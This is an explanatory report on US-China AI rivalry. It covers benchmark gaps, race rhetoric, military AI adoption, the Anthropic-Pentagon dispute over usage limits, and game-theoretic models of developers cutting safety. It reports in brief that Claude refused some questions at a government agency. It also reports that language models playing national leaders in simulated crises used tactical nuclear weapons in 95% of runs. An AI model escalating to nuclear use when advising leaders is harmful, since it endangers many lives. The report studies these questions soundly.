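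In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. It found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a set of simulated company networks, including one that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests.

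Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported scores from a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Ratings stood near 1,400 at the time, so a 1.7% lead was roughly 23 points, which means voters would have preferred the American model about 53% of the time. The two models were nearly tied on questions people ask a chatbot and can judge for themselves, but they could still have differed widely on long programming jobs or network attacks.

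| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: many tests combined into one index | Chinese models 7 months behind on average, 2023 to 2025 | Models released in 2026; how widely people use each model |
| AISI: hacking tests on two open Chinese models | 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026 | Every other skill; closed Chinese models; networks with active defenders |
| Stanford's AI Index: votes on chatbot answers | US lead of 1.7% in February 2025 | Work too long or difficult for voters to judge; how long catching up would take |

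All three also miss any model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

The measured gap can depend on the test, even for a single model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking, which agrees with AISI's result. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above the 90.9% of Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting software tools in other programming languages, it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Private tests are probably the better guide to the gap, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen and the public test is so easy for current models that the best ones all score about the same.

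Chinese developers' own claims tend to make the gap with US models look smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot published 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. An independent index ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

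Measuring China's lag in months can also understate the gap in ability after a sudden jump. If an American company releases a far better model tomorrow, the lag stays the same that day, because China's best model still matches the same older American one. Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the short tasks, but on a test of building attacks on browser software, CAISI scored it at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

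China's lag also depends partly on what the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Chinese labs train on answers from American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved and buy similar training data more cheaply. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs couldn't follow in this way. The shorter lag describes how soon China can match a model that already exists, which is more relevant to someone worried about hackers getting a Mythos-like model that anyone can download. The longer one is closer to how far behind China would be by itself, so it is more relevant to someone worried about China reaching AGI first.

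### Is "race" the right word?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it would make each side more suspicious and less willing to cooperate. An actual race could also push developers to cut corners on safety, and it could end in conflict or leave the winner with too much power.

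Later critics have mostly objected to what the word "race" implies about the contest. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a race has a finish line, a winner and a loser, which AI development may not have. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage, and attributes hundreds of billions of dollars of investment to that belief.

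Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has examined six signs that people cite as evidence that China is winning or about to catch up. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are outputs (commercial success, the use of open models and the spread of AI through the economy). She worries that Americans use these signs to argue against slowing down, even though Chinese models have stayed months behind on the usual measures. She thinks people confuse Beijing's plans with its achievements, and resources with capabilities.

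Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although some star researchers have left the United States for Chinese companies. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to try out their ideas freely. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little help without advanced chips.

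The supposed advantage in data is also smaller than it looks. Labs on both sides train on much the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Collecting more text also matters less than it used to. By one estimate, the first stage of training, which uses that text, falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

Her case on electricity is convincing, because chips are plainly the tighter limit. The talent figures are weaker evidence because they follow people who had already moved to the United States and don't measure how many good researchers never leave China. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

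Qian's argument is also about the frontier, whereas China may care more about adoption. Kumari reports that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If the goal is to influence what the rest of the world builds with, that is a real success, even though it doesn't mean Chinese models are more capable than American ones. Japan's largest model, which the Japanese government helped to fund, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3.

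People who defend talk of a race often reply that the rivalry is real, whatever it is called. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traces it to the first Trump administration's strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. Those documents reflected a belief that only China had the military, economic and technological strength to displace the United States, and the Biden administration largely kept that view. The two governments now restrict each other's access to chips and may soon do the same with models. By mid-2026 Washington was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Beijing was promising to retaliate, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*.

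The reply is right that a new word wouldn't end the rivalry, but two governments can fear and obstruct each other for decades without either having an endpoint to reach. Their rivalry therefore doesn't show that both countries are heading for AGI, or that the first to get there would win permanently. Those are the claims that make a month of safety testing seem like too long a delay.

### Does race talk change policy?

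Paul Triolo, a former US government analyst, told the Wall Street Journal that an AI arms race between the two countries "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", because neither can trust the other to respect limits. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution reports in *Chinese AI* that in discussions of AI policy, including some with staff at frontier developers, people often assume from the start that China will never slow down. This is useful evidence of what insiders believe, but it doesn't show that the belief changed their decisions.

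Governments may also use talk of a race to justify things they wanted to do anyway. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek published R1 the same day, but the markets didn't panic over it until a week later, so that shock can't explain the decision. An older fear of China might have contributed, but so might a general dislike of regulation.

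Chip policy is another reason for doubt. David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. One argument for such sales is that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, people cite the race both for and against selling a rival its most important supplies, so the race probably isn't what decides the matter for all of them.

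The evidence of influence is better for China, because the Journal's sources described the motives of officials at the time. But those officials were reacting to American models and chip controls, which would have worried them even if nobody in Washington had said "race". Separating the effect of the word "race" from the effect of the rivalry would take different evidence. Researchers could show legislators the same safety bill with and without a warning about China, or compare how similar bills fared before and after a scare like DeepSeek's, when the perceived lead shrank much more than the measured one. Minutes or memos in which officials dropped a safety rule and gave China as the reason would be better still.

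How officials talk about the lead is another clue. If they were weighing the value of speed against its risks, a comfortable lead should make them readier to slow down than a narrow one. But Bessent said that China was far behind, Sacks said that it was close, and both concluded that the United States had to press on. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer when she asked how large it would have to be.

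## How does rivalry bring AI into armed forces?

Armed forces would use AI even without rivals, because it can search satellite pictures and intercepted messages far faster than people can. Rivalry adds the fear that an enemy will find and act on such information sooner. That fear creates pressure to cut back on human checks of a system's work and on testing before use, because both slow the system down.

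### How human review becomes the slow step

Suppose two rival armies each need an hour between spotting a target and firing on it. Analysts spend 50 minutes working out what they are looking at, and a commander spends 10 deciding whether to shoot. If new software cuts one army's analysis to two minutes, that army can fire after 12 minutes, and the other will want the same software. The commander's decision now takes five-sixths of the total time, up from a sixth. The army could use some of the 48 minutes saved to check targets more carefully, but if it fears being slower than its enemy, the commander's 10 minutes are the obvious thing to cut next.

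The main American software of this kind is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes it as a tactical platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in real time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

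Software can also produce more targets than people can properly check. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that Israel used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 a day. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about another system, Lavender, which had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike, though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently. Nobody outside the military can check the officers' accounts against its records.

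In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers have added software that keeps following the target when the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that the software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call the drone off once the link is lost.

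American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. The military also confirmed using AI tools in its 2026 war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. That assurance means little unless we know how long those people had to decide and how often they overruled the software.

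Human checking has become a bottleneck in defensive work too. Organisations testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst had reviewed eight systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Anthropic expects checking to hold up the work and advises managers to assign more people to it. An agency repairing its own software usually has time to do that, but an army that thinks its enemy is about to fire may not.

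### What Washington and Beijing plan

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) In the Department of War (2026) strategy he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't explain whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement among the department's offices. His instructions are clearer:

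- Military users should get new AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where it should remove obstacles.
- Officials rank AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.
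- Within 180 days, every new AI contract must allow "any lawful use".

One of the strategy's seven leading projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Another gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff through the GenAI.mil platform.

The 30-day rule ties military testing to the commercial race. The lead on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, so a tester who spent six weeks on a model would often approve it just as a better one appeared. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). In May 2025, Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing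 office by about half.

Some safeguards may be easier to waive than they look. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Because the directive is department policy and not law, the board might be able to waive it.

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. Most of that was for drones and other aircraft. For 2027, it asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare. Even the larger request is small next to the $720 billion or more that four American technology companies expect to invest in 2026. This difference in spending helps explain why the Pentagon buys its general AI models from companies instead of building them.

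China publishes no comparable plan or AI budget for its armed forces. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. CSET researchers who studied Chinese procurement records estimated in 2021 that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

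Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this. CSET's Sam Bresnick read 64 journal articles in which Chinese military experts, writing for each other, sound less confident. They worried about poor data, unreliable systems and what they believed was a US lead. Hegseth wants to extend that lead, which gives the Chinese armed forces another reason to hurry.

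### How the companies changed their rules

Between 2024 and 2026 the four companies in the table all relaxed their restrictions on military use.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Military work that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Dropped that ban in January 2024 but still barred developing weapons | Anti-drone project with the arms maker Anduril (December 2024); Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (June 2025); classified networks (February 2026) |
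| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama from November 2024 | Headsets for soldiers, with Anduril (May 2025) |
| Google | From 2018, no AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Removed the pledge in February 2025 | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (July 2025); first model on GenAI.mil (December 2025) |
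| Anthropic | One usage policy for nearly all customers | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis for selected agencies in 2024, and later offensive cyber operations | Supply through Palantir (November 2024); Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million (July 2025) |

Google and Meta both gave international competition as a reason for loosening their limits on military use. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google wrote that there is a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Meta argued that open American models would help the United States stay ahead. OpenAI said its old policy wording had ruled out useful national security work, such as making software safer.

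The Meta case looks like a small security dilemma. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military tool from an early Llama model. Meta's rules forbade this, but Meta couldn't enforce them on a model that anyone could download, so in practice they restricted only people willing to follow them. The timing doesn't prove that the Chinese tool caused the change.

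Military contracts bring AI companies little revenue compared with their other sales. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was worth about one day of its revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But a government also regulates AI companies and buys heavily from their other customers, so it has much more power over those companies than its contracts alone would give it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

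The limits in Anthropic's military usage policy didn't seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

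In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to negotiate over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control. He also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to deal with. For example, American agencies can legally buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and a model could combine these into a profile of almost anyone, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent such profiling.

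Hegseth objected that a supplier should have no veto over military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

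On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. That ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing, both hold Pentagon contracts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

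OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Sam Altman later said the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement. The contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the limits Anthropic had wanted. But in the wording OpenAI published at the time, it accepted all lawful purposes and barred its AI from independently directing weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change, required human control.

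Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that nobody had shown any such sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

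In April the federal appeals court in Washington, citing an active military conflict, had refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, and the majority decided that this required no bad intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused some questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had read the record differently, noting that the refusals came from the ordinary commercial model and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation.

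The majority also found that the designation resulted from the failed contract talks, not from Anthropic's public criticism. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the second law requires malicious intent too. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would now count as a supply chain risk.

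Both sides based their arguments on the unpredictability of AI models. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic feared that Claude might kill the wrong people. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for a buyer, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. But other companies' models are unpredictable too. Anthropic differed from those companies in the limits it insisted on and its willingness to defend them in public.

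On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

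The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael said on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He complained that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go beyond the two limits in the court record, perhaps because Anthropic's offer to drop its other limits never became a signed contract.

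Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos in April. By 1 December, vetted US public-sector security teams could use the latest version of Mythos. Anthropic claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, but its total revenue has still grown enormously. A smaller company with fewer commercial customers would find it much harder to refuse the same demand.

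### Does early adoption make war safer?

The argument for adopting military AI early is strongest for defence against missiles and drones. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so for decades navies have let automatic guns fire at missiles. An attacker who expects such defences to work has less reason to attack. AI can also reduce mistakes, because software doesn't get tired and can compare a target with far more pictures and records than a team of analysts could.

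Even automatic defences can kill the wrong people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could have stopped the launches, but they had little time and little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

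AI is also harder to use as a deterrent than ships or missiles, because a government can't display its best software without helping a rival copy or defeat it. The rival has to guess how capable the software is, and may overestimate it. If each side believes the other can strike within minutes, leaders have less time to find out whether an apparent attack is real.

Language models could make this worse if leaders relied on their advice. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, and the models fired tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. No government is known to let a model make such decisions, and a model may behave differently in a game than in a real crisis. Still, the results are a good reason to test models thoroughly before using them to advise commanders.

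A commander who gets the analysis 48 minutes sooner can spend longer on the decision, which should make mistakes less likely, but rivalry pushes armies to use the saved time to fire sooner. Speed is much easier to justify in a system that shoots down missiles than in a general language model that helps choose which people to attack. Shooting down missiles is a narrow task that engineers can test repeatedly, and a slow response can be fatal. Mistakes in choosing whom to attack are harder to notice, and an extra month of testing the model would rarely decide a war.

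### Limits that states have accepted

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time American and Chinese leaders had agreed on such a limit for AI. Their statement isn't legally binding and provides for no inspections. It also leaves both countries free to use AI in attack-warning systems, where a false alarm could mislead the person who makes the decision.

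Limits on ordinary weapons have had less support from the major powers. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023, but China is not among them. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed principles for military AI, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

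In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution to hold more talks on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it, and the United States voted for it but opposed a similar resolution a year later.

The nuclear pledge was probably easier because neither country had much to gain by letting a machine launch its missiles. Each would want to keep that decision in human hands whatever the other did. But a drone that can choose its own target when its radio link fails offers a clear advantage, and a country that gave it up would need a way to verify that its rival had done the same. Inspectors could count the drones, but a change of software can make a human-controlled drone autonomous within a day.

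## Why would a developer that fears a disaster still cut safety?

Some leaders of AI companies publicly warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe while investing billions of dollars in building it. They may not believe their own warnings, but they could also be sincere and hurry anyway, because a developer that holds back may lose the race without making anyone much safer. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety even when all of them would be better off spending more. Mathematical models help show when that argument holds.

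### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote an early model that later researchers have built on. They imagined *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability *c*, somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
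- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 10, it gains only a tenth of that difference.

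Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their own budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams are in the same position, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If it wins, it can expect a payoff of *s*. If a rival wins, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the cut in safety brings an expected gain of

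(ε/μ) × *se*

But the team might have won without the cut, which had a probability of 1/*n*. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε for no benefit. The expected cost is

ε/*n*

The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal. Setting *se*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives

*s* = μ/(*en*)

The teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is how much a team minds losing relative to a disaster. If μ is smaller, the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ and *e* are both 1, that chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If μ is still 1 but two teams mind losing only half as much as a disaster, so that *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to zero.

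Extra teams are dangerous here because they give each team less reason to be careful. A team gains as much from cutting safety however many teams compete, but it has less to lose when there are more of them, because its own precautions matter only if it wins. With five teams, another team will probably win.

### Why it can be dangerous to know how rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team's capability is public. The strongest team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also the payoff it could then expect. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can be as careful as

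*s* = Δ/*e*

A leader with an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 can set its safety level no higher than 0.3. If it were more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take a bigger risk and win. With two teams and μ at 1, the average gap is one third, so the average chance of a disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams have no information.

The table applies their formulas to two levels of enmity, with μ at 1 throughout.

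| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Information does the most harm to two teams with low enmity. When neither knows the size of the gap between them, each acts as though it were about average, and both take full precautions. If they do know, they sometimes find they are almost level, and the leader can then take hardly any precautions without losing its lead.

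The AI companies of 2026 are closer to the bottom row than to the top one. Public tests give each company a fair idea of where its rivals stand, and the margins between leading models are often tiny. But the companies' enmity is probably low, because coming second is far from a catastrophe for them. Anthropic's quarterly sales more than doubled while OpenAI had the stronger model. A government that expects the winner to dominate it for good might mind losing much more. Low enmity reduces the risk a great deal, but it doesn't make a close and visible race safe. Suppose five teams mind a disaster five times as much as they mind losing, so that *e* is 0.2. They take full precautions if none of them knows anyone's capability, but the formula gives a 39% chance of disaster if they all know everyone's.

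However, Armstrong and his co-authors warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep up a joint slowdown. The other remedies in *Racing to the Precipice* are to merge teams, share discoveries, agree on common aims, and steer research towards methods that give reckless teams little advantage.

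Even in the paper's own model, merging teams doesn't always make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can reduce the chance of a disaster. Under these conditions only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

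### When one reckless developer endangers everyone

In the model above, a single AI determines the outcome, so only its maker's precautions matter. That describes a race to superintelligence reasonably well, but it is a poor description of today's market, where several companies sell powerful systems at once. Polborn (2025) studied a contest more like that market in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, but past some point that nobody knows in advance, they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends on the least restricted system.

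A competitor that is more careful than its rivals gives up strength without reducing the danger, so in any stable outcome all of them choose the same restrictions. The competitor most eager to win alone determines how strict those restrictions can be. If three companies are terrified of a disaster and a fourth is only worried, all four act as if they were only worried.

How much safety developers give up depends on how decisive a small advantage is, which Polborn represents with a number, α. If one of two companies has a system 10% stronger than the other's, it wins 52% of the time when α is 1 and 72% of the time when α is 10. If α is high enough, every company drops all its restrictions, even if winning is worth almost nothing to any of them compared with surviving, because a small difference in recklessness is nearly certain to decide who wins.

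In the same model, it is always stable for every company to be completely reckless, but a more careful arrangement can also be stable if α isn't too high. When both are stable, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in an assurance game. If they choose one after another instead of all at once, they can avoid the reckless one.

Contrary to Armstrong and his co-authors, Polborn finds that companies are most reckless when only two compete, and that adding more makes them less so. In a crowded contest, a slightly stronger system is less likely to change who wins, so a company gains less by accepting the extra danger. By his formula, though, this is true only when the most eager competitor would lose more from a disaster than it would gain by winning. If it would gain more than it would lose, adding a third competitor makes the companies more reckless.

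### Racing for something worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) takes a different view of races with many firms than Polborn's work from a year earlier. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in "doom". When the same resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

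They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms have cut safety so far that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but they still race for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer that fears a disaster could still cut safety. Suppose five equal firms are racing to build AGI. There is a 60% chance that AGI causes a disaster and every firm loses 100. Otherwise, the winner gains 100 and the others gain nothing. On average, the winner loses 20 (40% of 100 minus 60% of 100) and the other four lose 60 each. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one that does.

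A firm that joins the race has a one-in-five chance of losing 20 and a four-in-five chance of losing 60, so its expected loss is 52. If it dropped out and the danger stayed the same, it would lose 60. Dziuda explains in the university's own account of the research that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

This reasoning assumes that the danger would stay the same if the developer dropped out. In this example, dropping out would be the better choice if it brought the chance of disaster below 52%. One small company among dozens couldn't expect to have that effect, but one of the three or four leading developers might, especially if the others are hurrying mainly because of it. So the argument that "someone else will build it anyway" is strongest for the firms with the least effect on the outcome, although people most want to explain the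 leading firms' decisions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a separate model, based on the mathematics of investment under uncertainty. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and launch as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The two models agree because both assume that a catastrophe hits everyone and that the prize goes mostly to the winner, so their agreement is not independent evidence that AI companies are in such a position. The pressure to race weakens if either assumption fails. For example, a well-designed liability law would make the firm that caused the harm pay for more of it than its rivals did, so losing the race would be less bad than winning it recklessly.

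### Four policies and their side effects

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn used their model to compare several policies, and each of them can improve matters in some circumstances.

Mergers reduce the number of firms, which eases the pressure for speed. They also have drawbacks, since Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. The case for mergers also depends on the industry's total resources staying fixed. A new AI company usually brings new investors, so blocking or absorbing it might keep their money out of AI altogether, unlike combining two existing laboratories. Polborn's earlier model also suggests that merging five companies into two could make them more reckless. In all these models, a single developer would be safer than two rivals, though a monopoly over AGI would have obvious dangers.

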